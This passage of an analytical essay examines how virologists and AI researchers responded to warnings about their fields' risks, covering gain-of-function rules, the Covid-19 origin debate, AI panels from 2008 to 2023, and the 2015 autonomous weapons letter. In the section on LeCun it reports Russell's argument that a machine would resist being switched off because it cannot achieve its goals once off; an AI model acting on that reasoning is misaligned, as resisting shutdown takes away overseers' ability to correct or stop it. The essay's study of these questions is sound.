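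The organizers of the two statements had different things to lose. Lipsitch could study epidemics without the disputed experiments, whereas virologists would have to justify them or give them up. This fits the prediction that warnings come disproportionately from people who have little to lose by giving them. But the two sides would probably have disagreed even if none of them had depended on a grant, because virologists know laboratory precautions from daily practice, while epidemiologists are trained to calculate how a single infection can spread to many people.

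Some of the field's arguments are harder to attribute to training. In 2014 Imperiale and two colleagues, Arturo Casadevall and Don Howard, argued that the benefit of advancing knowledge is almost impossible to quantify but potentially great enough to justify taking more risk. When Lipsitch presented his risk calculations at a workshop, Fouchier told him, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." Accepting both arguments would have meant counting benefits that nobody could measure while ignoring risks because nobody could measure them. Leaders of nanotechnology had treated speculative benefits and harms in the same lopsided way.

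### Rules that caught the wrong experiments

The Obama administration paused funding that October to give itself time to assess the research and write a lasting policy. Racaniello wrote "WTF?" on social media.

The pause and the suspicion that came with it also disrupted safer research. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had to suspend all his laboratory's work on seasonal flu, though he was not proposing to create a new virus. Seema Lakdawala had cut back her work with dangerous pathogens when she started her own laboratory in Pittsburgh. When she received weakened bird flu viruses in 2017, university safety officers mistook them for a regulated kind and brought the police to confiscate them. She hired a lawyer, and says the university eventually acknowledged the viruses were not dangerous.

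Such experiences help explain why virologists with no part in the disputed experiments defended them. They expected outsiders to draw the line in the wrong place, and some did. Tirole's theory suggests another response, helping outsiders tell the dangerous experiments from the rest. The virologist Gustavo Palacios recommended something similar in 2024, when he argued for turning the field's unwritten norms into enforceable rules.

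Research that later became notorious also continued throughout the pause. EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, was studying bat coronaviruses with NIH money and passing some of that money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Ralph Baric, an American virologist who worked on the project, suggested that it fell outside the pause's definition because the virus was already adapted to human cells.

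The government ended the pause in 2017 and introduced a review system known as P3CO. If the NIH thought an experiment could be "reasonably anticipated" to create or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential, it referred the proposal to a committee in the health department, whose members were anonymous. The committee advised the NIH, which made the final decision. In its first years the committee seems to have rejected nothing outright. Two projects from before the pause resumed, and the committee approved a third with changes, though the NIH then redirected the money to other methods. The EcoHealth project again went ahead without special review.

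Researchers whom the NIH did refer for review could find the system exasperating. One team applied in February 2022 to study why certain naturally occurring mutations helped the Covid-19 virus to spread. The committee turned the team down in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. The field had opposed a general assessment of risks and benefits in 2014, and it now had a system that critics considered too lax and secretive and that applicants found nearly impossible to navigate.

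### The origin of Covid-19 as a test of conduct

Covid-19 first appeared in the city where EcoHealth's Chinese partner studied bat coronaviruses. The virus either passed to people from animals, as several earlier epidemic viruses had, or came from a laboratory. Many researchers think the evidence favours an animal origin, while the CIA and some other US agencies lean towards a laboratory origin with low or moderate confidence. *A Critical Analysis of the Evidence for the SARS-CoV-2 Origin Hypotheses* (2023), an editorial in a microbiology journal, concluded that the available information cannot readily refute either explanation and that a definitive answer is unlikely.

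Whether or not COVID-19 came from a laboratory, the question of its origin was a test of how virologists behave when the truth might badly damage their field. Public belief that a laboratory had caused the pandemic would do the field far more harm than anything Fouchier's critics had threatened, and virologists were also the people best qualified to study the virus's genome.

In February 2020 *The Lancet* published a letter in which 27 scientists condemned "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. The signatories declared no competing interests, but Peter Daszak, president of EcoHealth Alliance, had organized the letter. Emails later released under freedom of information laws show that he had considered leaving his own name and Baric's off it, so that the statement would have "some distance from us". Baric agreed, because "otherwise it looks self-serving and we lose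 impact". Daszak eventually signed, but Baric did not. In June 2021 *The Lancet* published a fuller account of Daszak's interests.

Berg, too, had feared looking self-serving at Asilomar, but he wanted the scientists to respond with stricter rules, while Daszak and Baric discussed how to hide the connection that would make people suspicious. Daszak may well have believed everything in the letter. He knew the Wuhan scientists and their work, and if he thought the accusations were false, he had an honest reason to defend them. But readers who thought the letter was an independent judgment could not take his interest into account, so they gave the letter more weight than it deserved.

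The second influential text was *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2*, which Kristian Andersen and four colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* that March. They argued from the genome that nobody had deliberately engineered the virus, and added that "we do not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". Journalists and fact-checkers relied on the two publications to dismiss the laboratory theory, and Facebook temporarily removed posts suggesting that scientists had modified the virus, according to *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* (2023).

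### What the authors wrote in private

Andersen had been much less sure six weeks earlier. On 31 January he emailed Fauci that some of the virus's features "(potentially) look engineered", but that this opinion could change. The next day he and several other virologists discussed this on a conference call with Fauci, Collins and Jeremy Farrar, the head of the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. On 2 February he wrote to his co-authors that a laboratory escape was "so friggin' likely" because the Wuhan laboratory was already doing this type of work. On 8 February he wrote that they had been trying to disprove any laboratory theory, but that the evidence "isn't conclusive enough" for high confidence in any explanation.

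Some of those involved also worried about the consequences of taking the theory seriously. Andrew Rambaut, a co-author, predicted a "shit show" if anyone serious accused China of even an accidental release. He suggested that since they could not distinguish natural evolution from an escape, they should be content to ascribe the virus to natural processes. Andersen called this reasonable, though he said he hated it when politics entered science. Fouchier, who had been on the call, wrote that further debate would do "unnecessary harm to science in general and science in China in particular". Collins feared harm to "science and international harmony".

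Only some of this concern was about protecting the field. Rambaut was worried about a quarrel between governments during an emergency, which someone with no tie to virology might have feared just as much. Fouchier was explicitly worried about science, but he did not co-write the paper, and he also thought a laboratory origin highly unlikely. The messages show that these people considered the consequences when they discussed the evidence, but not that the consequences decided what the authors believed.

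Andersen and his co-author Robert Garry told a House of Representatives committee in July 2023 that they had changed their view in response to new data, as scientists should. A feature that had looked suspicious in January was later found in a pangolin coronavirus, which showed that it could arise in nature. Both men denied that Fauci had steered them. Their explanation is plausible for the change between early February and March, since the pangolin findings were real and directly addressed the reason for their suspicion.

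It does not explain the paper's certainty as well. The genome argument was mainly evidence against engineering. It could not rule out that a researcher had caught an unmodified virus collected from bats, as Rambaut had said in February. In mid-April, a month after publication, Andersen told his co-authors that he was still not fully convinced that nobody had grown the virus in a laboratory. Perhaps he had new doubts after reading more about the Wuhan institute's research, but he and his co-authors did not tell their readers about them.

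Other scientists had an innocent reason to dismiss a laboratory origin in 2020. According to *Can Science Help Resolve the Controversy on the Origins of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic?* (2021), the theory at that time mostly concerned a deliberately engineered virus, and scientists became more open to it in 2021, when suspicion shifted to an accident. This explains the attitude of people who knew only what they read, but it does not explain *Proximal Origin*, which was written by scientists who had discussed an accidental escape from the beginning.

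When the NIH cancelled a grant for bat coronavirus research, Fauci's adviser David Morens worked to have it restored and to counter claims of a laboratory leak, according to prosecutors cited in FOX 29's *Former Fauci adviser pleads guilty to concealing COVID records*. He used a personal email account to keep his correspondence out of reach of public records requests. In August 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to defraud the United States (Carlson and Stein, 2026, *Former Fauci adviser Dr. David Morens pleads guilty to concealing COVID-related records*). His plea concerned the hiding of records and has no bearing on where the virus came from.

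### The complaint that the theory endangers research

In 2023 virologists defended themselves as a group. In *Virology under the Microscope*, Felicia Goodrum and more than 150 others said that most virologists had been open-minded about the origin of COVID-19 and had followed the best evidence, which favoured an animal source. They also asked scientists and public figures to "limit speculation" that could feed conspiracy theories. A reply, *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics*, agreed that distrust of science was disastrous but faulted them for not admitting that scientists had helped to cause it.

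In August 2024, Goodrum and 40 other scientists took the argument further in the *Journal of Virology*. They argued that people were promoting the lab-leak theory without evidence, and that this had damaged scientific institutions and exposed researchers to harassment. They warned that it might also leave the world less able to respond to the next pandemic, because researchers would avoid or leave the work.

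The harm to researchers is real. Anice Lowen, a virologist at Emory University, described students who start a project, find two or three years later that the political mood has changed, and then have to worry about personal attacks if they publish. But that harm doesn't make the lab-leak theory less likely to be true. The 41 scientists also argued that nobody had produced evidence of a leak, and that argument doesn't depend on whether the theory hurt anyone. Combining the two arguments made it harder for outsiders to tell whether virologists rejected the theory because it was weak or because it was dangerous to them. A reader who suspected the second reason, like the councillor in the first section's example, would learn little from their denials.

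### From stricter review to a ban

In May 2024, the Biden administration issued a policy that required special review for more experiments and combined the overlapping rules on dangerous pathogens, but it was narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024) but regretted that the government would not publish detailed information about the risky projects. Other supporters of tighter rules called it the most robust system in the world for this kind of research but wanted Congress to extend it to privately funded work, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

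The policy was due to take effect in May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a stricter replacement. Jay Bhattacharya, the new NIH director, said at the signing that the public could now say "no, don't take this risk". By September the order's deadlines had passed without new rules, according to Reason (2025). Meanwhile the NIH identified projects to terminate or suspend. About half of the 40 it paused concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

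The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), prohibits federal funding for experiments that have one of seven outcomes, or a substantial risk of one, and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". These outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it to evade immunity or treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Earlier rules applied to listed pathogens or to those with pandemic potential, but the new policy covers any biological agent. A new independent body must review research that might qualify, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Purely computational work is mostly exempt. The ban does not cover privately funded research, and restricting that would require further legislation.

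*Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026) justified the ban by citing the research's danger to American lives and national security. Scientists objected that they could not tell what the ban covered. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch said officials could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the government intended to discourage all research on infectious disease.

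The American Society for Microbiology said it supported robust oversight but warned that the policy would "impede our ability as a nation" to respond to outbreaks. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, one of the society's officers, welcomed the policy as a step towards making other countries meet American standards, but argued that the United States itself should invest in safer facilities instead of prohibiting research. As predicted in the second section, he preferred limits on other people. He may also be right that American laboratories are safer than many abroad.

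Little had changed for the affected researchers by late 2026. In July, the NIH announced that flagged projects would stay paused until it had issued its own instructions and the review body existed. Agencies had until mid-November to publish their instructions, but late that month Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still told institutions to watch for them. Meanwhile, the NIH had proposed replacing its recombinant DNA guidelines with a policy covering all biohazards. It had also revived a network for studying emerging diseases but banned its members from searching for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026).

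### Whether defensiveness or politics cost virologists their influence

The New Atlantis faults virologists for never making a forceful public case, before Covid-19, for why taxpayers should fund experiments that might endanger them. Most people did not know that such experiments existed. Experts on both sides argued in journals and committees about the size of the risks and benefits, as though calculating these could settle how much danger a society should accept. When the pandemic made the question public, the field had few outside supporters. One longtime critic told the magazine that virologists had failed to plan for a second Trump victory much as they had failed to take a laboratory leak seriously.

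Many scientists reply that politicians exploited the pandemic to attack science. The timing supports them, since the government was refining its review system until the 2024 election and moved to a ban only afterwards. The same administration also restricted research outside virology. In January 2026 the NIH stopped funding work with fetal tissue from elective abortions and paused approval of new embryonic stem cell lines. Virologists' conduct cannot explain those decisions, so the administration was evidently willing to restrict biology for other reasons. Lipsitch's complaint about the new rules shows that it did not simply adopt the views of the field's scientific critics either.

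Virologists were likely to face stricter review under either party, although the ban depended on who won the election. The Biden administration had also tightened the rules, and in September 2024 a Senate committee approved, with votes from both parties, a bill to take decisions about funding this research away from the NIH. The pandemic would probably have brought some of this even if every virologist had behaved perfectly. Imperiale and Casadevall, two of the best-known defenders of the research, conceded in August 2020 that their opponents had been right about how unprepared the world was.

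Their conduct probably did the most damage by making them less believable when they opposed the ban. If the *Lancet* signatories had disclosed Daszak's interests and Andersen's group had published its doubts, some politicians would still have accused virologists of causing the pandemic. But they would have found much less to use in the emails, and undecided people would have had less reason to think scientists were hiding something.

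## Reassuring the public about long-term danger: AI researchers, 2008 to 2023

Virologists were defending experiments they already knew how to do. AI researchers who discussed loss of control in 2008 were in a position more like the chemists', because nobody could build the machines that frightened people. But chemists could disown assemblers, whereas machines as intelligent as people had long been a goal of AI research, so a researcher who warned the public about such machines would be warning it about what could happen if the field succeeded.

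### Two collapses in funding

AI had already lost much of its funding twice because it had disappointed people, not because it had harmed them. Researchers call these periods AI winters, and Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates the two major ones to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. In Britain, support for AI fell sharply after the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for the national research council in 1973 and reported that it had not delivered what it promised.

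The term "AI winter" comes from a public debate at the 1984 meeting of the AAAI, the field's professional association. According to Wikipedia, Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, two leading researchers who had lived through the first winter, told businesses that enthusiasm for AI was out of control and that disappointment would certainly follow. They expected pessimism to spread from researchers to the press and then to funders, and the second winter began three years later.

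Researchers also gave up on ideas that later proved valuable. Many abandoned neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain, around 1970. Yoshua Bengio told ACM ByteCast (2024) that when he began studying them as a graduate student in 1985, nobody else at his university was interested. He later became one of the founders of deep learning, the kind of neural network research behind today's AI.

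Researchers who remembered the AI winters had reason to dislike predictions of catastrophe as much as predictions of utopia, since both imply that AI will soon be enormously powerful. In the second section's model, w is the harm that a warning does to the field, and part of that harm was the danger that funders would see the warning as more hype.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the AAAI, set up a panel on AI's long-term future and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. The 25 members listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* include Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Tom Mitchell, all prominent AI researchers. The list does not include Joy or the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose writings had done much to interest the public in the subject.

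Horvitz wanted the field to respond to technology enthusiasts and people worried about intelligent machines because both groups were getting louder. "Sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement," he said in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). He compared the enthusiasts' ideas to the Rapture, the belief that the faithful will be carried up to heaven.

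After months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met at Asilomar in February 2009. That August, the interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about large-scale loss of control. One group of panelists suggested telling people outside the field about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists were comfortable. The group also wanted to draw attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges" and to AI's benefits.

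The panelists still agreed that more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying what complex computer systems might do, to avoid unexpected behaviour. Some also wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion better, and the report predicted that technical work would improve understanding of how likely one was. The panel was therefore proposing to tell the public that the likelihood was low before anyone had done the research that might establish how high it was.

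The report gives little of the reasoning behind the scientists' comfort. Its main argument is that AI was not moving fast enough to require urgent action. Horvitz and Selman wrote that the biologists of 1975 had faced rapid developments, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". Slow progress is a good reason not to call for a moratorium, but the argument barely addresses what would happen if progress sped up.

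The panel may also have been less united than its summary suggests. David McAllester, who chaired the group that discussed long-term outcomes, later said that many people had supported the wording, but he would not dismiss the possibility of an AI chain reaction within a few decades. As at Asilomar in 1975, outsiders who read only the official statement would have underestimated the disagreement.

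The panelists discussed other dangers more readily. They warned that criminals and hostile governments might use AI to make malware that could learn, and recommended research on defences before anyone tried it. Mitchell told The New York Times that he had arrived thinking Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions, and left wanting to speak out about the collection of personal data. Researchers trying to protect their field's reputation would rather discuss misuse by criminals than their own research goals. But a disinterested panel might have made the same choice, because superintelligent machines, unlike criminals, did not exist in 2009.

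In the same newspaper article, Paul Berg advised scientists to engage the public before opposition hardened. He said that "if you wait too long and the sides become entrenched," as with genetically modified foods, people talk past each other. His advice did not specify what researchers should tell the public. He and his colleagues had warned of a danger and stopped their experiments, while the AI panel planned to announce that the danger was unlikely. The article's headline suggests that the panel's first attempt to reassure the public went poorly.

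About five years after the panel, Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a talk, that the warnings had come from outside AI and that panelists had found them "too alarmist" and perhaps "over-hyped". This is evidence that the source of the warnings affected how researchers received them. It may have been reasonable to discount warnings from outsiders who knew less about the technology, but their lack of expertise was not a reason to think the danger was small.

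### The AI100 report and overpopulation on Mars

In 2014 Horvitz started a longer project at Stanford University, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), in which a panel was to report every five years. He and his wife endowed it, according to GeekWire. In a founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Horvitz listed questions for the study, including how public anxiety about loss of control might cause a "slow down or shutdown of important AI research". He wrote that such anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted".

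This is an open statement of the wish to protect the field, though Horvitz also mentioned harm to the public, arguing that delays in using AI in medicine were already causing deaths. He also proposed studying whether loss of control was possible and how to make it less likely. He thought studies could reduce anxiety by showing either that the feared outcomes were not feasible or how to prevent them. Both findings would help the field's reputation, but only learning how to prevent those outcomes would make people safer.

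*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), the first AI100 report, had 17 authors, five of whom had sat on the AAAI panel. They "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They added that nobody had developed machines with lasting goals of their own or was likely to do so soon (quoted in Colyer, 2016, *Artificial Intelligence and life in 2030*). Horvitz repeated this passage in his slides on the study (AI100, 2016), under the heading "On Concerns with 'Rise of the Machines'".

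Stuart Russell agreed that AI was not an imminent threat, according to comments reprinted by the website gotcha!. The dispute was over a stronger claim elsewhere in the report, that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that some AI researchers considered this too pessimistic. The panel's task was to imagine life in a city in 2030, which did not require deciding what would ever be possible. Smalley had similarly gone from doubting particular designs for assemblers to saying that such machines would never arrive.

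Andrew Ng made the more modest claim that worrying about superintelligent AI was like worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars", a problem too distant to deserve attention. Russell answered that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparation will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thought the comparison was misleading, because nobody was sending billions of people to Mars, whereas governments and companies were already spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought a fairer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

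Ng's position is easier to defend if nobody could usefully prepare at the time. Engineers can plan for an asteroid because they know what it is, but researchers in 2016 did not know what kind of system might one day exceed human abilities. Safety methods designed for the wrong kind might have been useless.

### Russell's charge of tribalism

In 2019 Russell suggested why the AI100 report had claimed that superhuman AI was probably impossible. He suspected "tribalism", an instinct to close ranks against what researchers saw as attacks on AI, because the report gave no argument for the claim and made it during a period of rapid progress. He compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He also found it odd to defend AI by predicting that it would never achieve its goals.

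Russell had collected other dismissals he thought hardly worth refuting, such as that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Some researchers also treated anyone who mentioned risks as an enemy of the technology. Etzioni, who had served on both panels, likened Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking to weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms, and complained that gloomy predictions ignored AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents. Russell replied that people do not accuse nuclear safety engineers of being against electricity.

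Intelligent people may use bad arguments because they chose the conclusion first, but people also argue badly for conclusions they reached honestly, especially when they consider a question too silly to deserve much thought. Russell picked the weakest of the dozens of arguments he had heard, and he had a book to promote and a research centre devoted to the problem. He may also have read too much into the AI100 sentence. It began by mentioning the movies, so it may have meant only that Hollywood's robots were unrealistic, though in that case it was carelessly worded.

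Tribalism would help explain why researchers defend a large field even though each of them gains little by doing so. People who feel that an attack on AI is an attack on them may defend the field without thinking about grants.

### Bengio on looking away

Bengio described having this kind of feeling himself in a 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of Russell's 2019 book and followed its argument that machines might pursue goals people did not intend, but he kept feeling good about his own research, "somehow looking the other way". Most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, he wrote, so they brush aside painful thoughts or take comfort in reassuring arguments.

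Bengio made similar remarks about his colleagues that autumn in an interview with Lovely, *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*. He said that when he first came across the idea of existential risk from AI, about ten years earlier, it "was not a subject" in machine learning. He guessed that the share of researchers paying attention had since risen from 0.1 percent to perhaps 5 percent, and said that most still felt uncomfortable about the question. One of his master's students, David Krueger, had been worried about it for a decade, but Bengio "didn't really pay too much attention".

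This comes close to describing a taboo, but people can avoid a subject without punishing anyone who raises it. Bengio supervised Krueger despite their disagreement, and thought it was good that some people studied AI safety. Yampolskiy's story that senior researchers complained to the people who wrote a paper on malevolent AI is better evidence of pressure to keep quiet, though it is secondhand.

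Bengio's account is unusually valuable because few scientists admit that pride affected their judgment. But he wrote it after changing his mind, and people who have adopted a new view may remember their old one as blindness even if it seemed sensible at the time. He described a wish to protect his self-image, and did not give fear of regulation or lost funding as a reason for looking away. His essay therefore supports Russell's explanation better than it supports the idea that researchers were deliberately protecting the field.

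### What the evidence looked like at the time

In the same essay, Bengio gave ordinary scientific reasons for his earlier calm. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and his lab's systems were so much less competent than people that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to benefit greatly from AI long before it became dangerous. He also assumed that human-level systems would work quite differently from his own, which made it hard to design safeguards for them.

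The systems really were weak. Selman described the robot car Stanley, demonstrated in 2005, as driving "blind", and planning software generally needed someone else to supply a description of the machine's surroundings. The researchers who were sceptical in 2009 had also seen decades of overoptimism in their field, so it was reasonable for them to forecast slow progress, regardless of how that affected their reputation.

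The arguments for worrying were speculative too. Nobody had built a system capable enough to resist its operators, so researchers could not test the claim that one would. They usually settled disagreements with experiments and measurements, but here they had only arguments, often from philosophers and futurists. Some of the futurists also promised immortality. A careful scientist with no stake in AI could have considered all this in 2009 and decided to work on something else.

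The AAAI panel was as sceptical of Kurzweil's singularity as of robot uprisings, which is also some evidence that it was not biased. Leaders of nanotechnology, by contrast, had dismissed speculative dangers while promising speculative benefits. The panel's scepticism is what one would expect from people applying the same standard of evidence to both. However, a field that feared another AI winter would also have wanted to distance itself from both, so the panel's even-handedness does not rule out bias.

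### Who changed their minds

Both AI's capability and investment in the field rose quickly after 2012. If researchers had dismissed the danger because AI was weak, they should have become more worried as it improved, whereas if they were protecting the field, they should have become quieter as it gained more money and prestige to lose.

By about 2014 Selman reported a change of sentiment among "a good fraction of AI researchers". He attributed it mainly to machines finally beginning to see and hear, and he listed commercial interest, on a scale new to the field, among the causes of faster progress. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, named Horvitz, Selman and McAllester as respected researchers who took the subject seriously. Horvitz and Selman had chaired the panel that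 wanted to reassure the public. The institute had an obvious interest in claiming eminent supporters, and its list does not show how worried each of them was.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 provides a sharper test. Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed, and he revised his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive from decades or centuries to 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He told ACM ByteCast that he had expected machines to take at least ten years, or even several decades, to master language. Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, was also surprised, even though he worked at Google, which was developing similar models. Many of their colleagues revised their forecasts too. In a 2023 survey cited by Lovely, the median machine learning researcher gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2047, 13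 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

Bengio and Hinton had little to gain for the field by warning that AI might end in catastrophe. They had helped create the technology, which was suddenly famous and attracting huge investment. In May 2023, the month Hinton left Google, both signed a public statement about the risk of extinction. The evidence explains their change of mind better than the field's interests do.

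Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not change his mind. According to Owen, Bengio has worried that commercial incentives lead executives such as LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, to play down risk. But LeCun's main argument, as Russell reported it in 2019, was that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. That argument did not depend on AI being far away, so a better chatbot gave him no particular reason to abandon it. Russell thought the argument was wrong because a machine would resist being switched off whatever its instincts, since it cannot achieve any goal once it is off.

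The three men had built their careers on the same methods and had the same field's reputation to protect, yet they came to different conclusions. The wish to protect the field therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though it may have affected how much evidence each of them required. Bengio had known Russell's argument for more than three years before he acted on it. His long forecasts explain why he did not panic in 2019, but they explain less well why he was so incurious. His range of "decades to centuries" had always included the possibility of a few decades, which is a short time to solve a problem that nobody knew how to solve. His account of looking away is most convincing as an explanation for this lack of curiosity.

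Personal circumstances may have made it easier for some researchers to speak. Bengio and Hinton had tenure or were near retirement, and no colleague could plausibly call them ignorant of the technology, as Etzioni had called Musk and Hawking. This fits the second section's prediction that warnings will come from people with little to lose. Krueger is an exception because he raised the subject as a student.

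Bengio's interests have also changed since 2023. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that develops safer kinds of AI, with $30 million in funding, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*. Its backers include the Gates Foundation and donors concerned about existential risk. These interests cannot explain his change of mind two years earlier, but they are relevant to what he says now, because someone running such an organization has an incentive to believe both that the danger is serious and that its research can reduce it. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his own research pointed to a technical solution.

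### How far AI has outrun the forecasts

The sceptics were badly wrong about the pace of progress. Selman's slides gave an example of the common sense that computers still lacked: if a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", which was made of Styrofoam? Chatbots now answer such questions easily. By 2026, AI models were beating human baselines on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics, and scores on a widely used programming benchmark had risen from 60 percent to nearly 100, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). Ray Perrault, co-chair of the committee behind the AI Index, Stanford's annual survey of the field, told SRI that researchers could not have anticipated the pace of recent years.

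Faster progress removes the reason that the AAAI panel and Bengio had relied on most, but it does not prove that people will lose control of AI, since the sceptics' doubts about control did not all rest on their forecasts. AI100 published its third report in November 2026, under a standing committee chaired by Sheila McIlraith, another member of the 2009 panel (AI100). Stanford HAI (2026), the institute that runs the study, wrote in its summary that AI "has outrun both expectations and governance". The panels of 2009 and 2016 had also expected slower progress than the field made. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the third report also concluded that scaling, or improving AI by using more data and computing power, was hitting limits.

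## Condemning what others do with the technology: AI researchers and autonomous weapons

In July 2015, when many AI researchers still thought loss of control was too remote to worry about, more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers signed a public warning about weapons that choose and attack their own targets. Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia, announced the letter at a conference in Buenos Aires (Tegmark, 2015, *Open letter on AI weapons*). The signatories gave their field's reputation as one of their reasons. Scientists rarely do this in public, and because the signatories did, we can ask how much concern for reputation contributed to their warning.

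### What the signatories argued

The letter defined autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention", such as armed quadcopters that search for people matching a description and kill them. It excluded cruise missiles and drones whose targets a person chooses. The signatories expected armies to be able to use autonomous weapons within years.

The signatories' main argument was that if one major power developed these weapons, others would follow in an arms race. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so armies could mass-produce them cheaply until they became "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Terrorists, dictators and warlords would then buy them on the black market. The signatories thought the weapons ideal for assassinations, subduing populations and killing members of a particular ethnic group. They acknowledged that robots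 could spare the lives of an army's own soldiers, but warned that this might also make governments readier to go to war. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

Reputation appears only in part of one sentence near the end of the letter. Without that sentence, the case for a ban would be just as strong, because cheap autonomous weapons would be dangerous even if nobody blamed AI researchers for them. Reputation can't explain most of the signatures either. A copy from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists 20,171 signatories, 85 percent of whom did not work in AI or robotics. Signatories such as Stephen Hawking and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had no reputation as AI researchers to protect.

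Concern for reputation may have mattered more to the organizers and the field's leaders. The signers included fourteen current and past presidents of AI and robotics associations, who have an unusually large stake in how the public sees their field. But they are also the people any organizer would ask first. The sentence about reputation may have been meant to persuade colleagues, much as Berg used the threat of outside rules to persuade biologists.

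Some AI researchers thought the argument was poor. Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, doubted that a machine could soon tell a child soldier from a child playing at war, when people looking at the same photographs could not. They also saw a tension between the arms race and the black market, because if only major powers could afford to develop the weapons, warlords were unlikely to get them cheaply. But software can be expensive to write and almost free to copy, which weakens this objection, and they conceded that some weapons might be easy to replicate.

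Concern for scientists' credibility was a reason to criticize the letter as well as to sign it. Ganascia and colleagues warned that if scientists made public claims that their knowledge did not support, people might "come to doubt future declarations of scientists on ethical matters".

### A ban that fell on armies

The AI researchers addressed military uses of their work, a subject the organizers of Asilomar had avoided, and a ban on autonomous weapons was easy for their field to support. If a robot massacred civilians, the public would probably blame AI, but the signatories could say in advance that armies were responsible. The ban would also have left nearly all their research unrestricted. A researcher could sign the letter and keep improving image recognition, even though the same software might help a drone find a person.

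This fits the second section's model, which predicts that researchers will support limits on armies more readily than limits on their own experiments. The signatories allowed for other military work, writing that AI could make battlefields safer "without creating new tools for killing people". Ganascia and colleagues replied that the arguments against autonomous weapons applied equally to other uses of AI in defence.

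The narrow ban has innocent explanations. A program that steers an armed drone can also steer one that delivers medicine, so a ban on the research would have deprived civilians of its benefits. The exemption for defensive weapons probably had more to do with diplomacy than with researchers' convenience. An essay in The Conversation pointed out that many governments had spent billions on defensive systems such as the Patriot missile and would never agree to give them up. A group with no stake in the field might have proposed the same ban, so the letter's scope is only weak evidence that its signatories were protecting their field.

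### What the chemists had done

The signatories also wrote that chemists and biologists had "broadly supported" the agreements prohibiting chemical and biological weapons. American chemists, however, had fought the most important early agreement.

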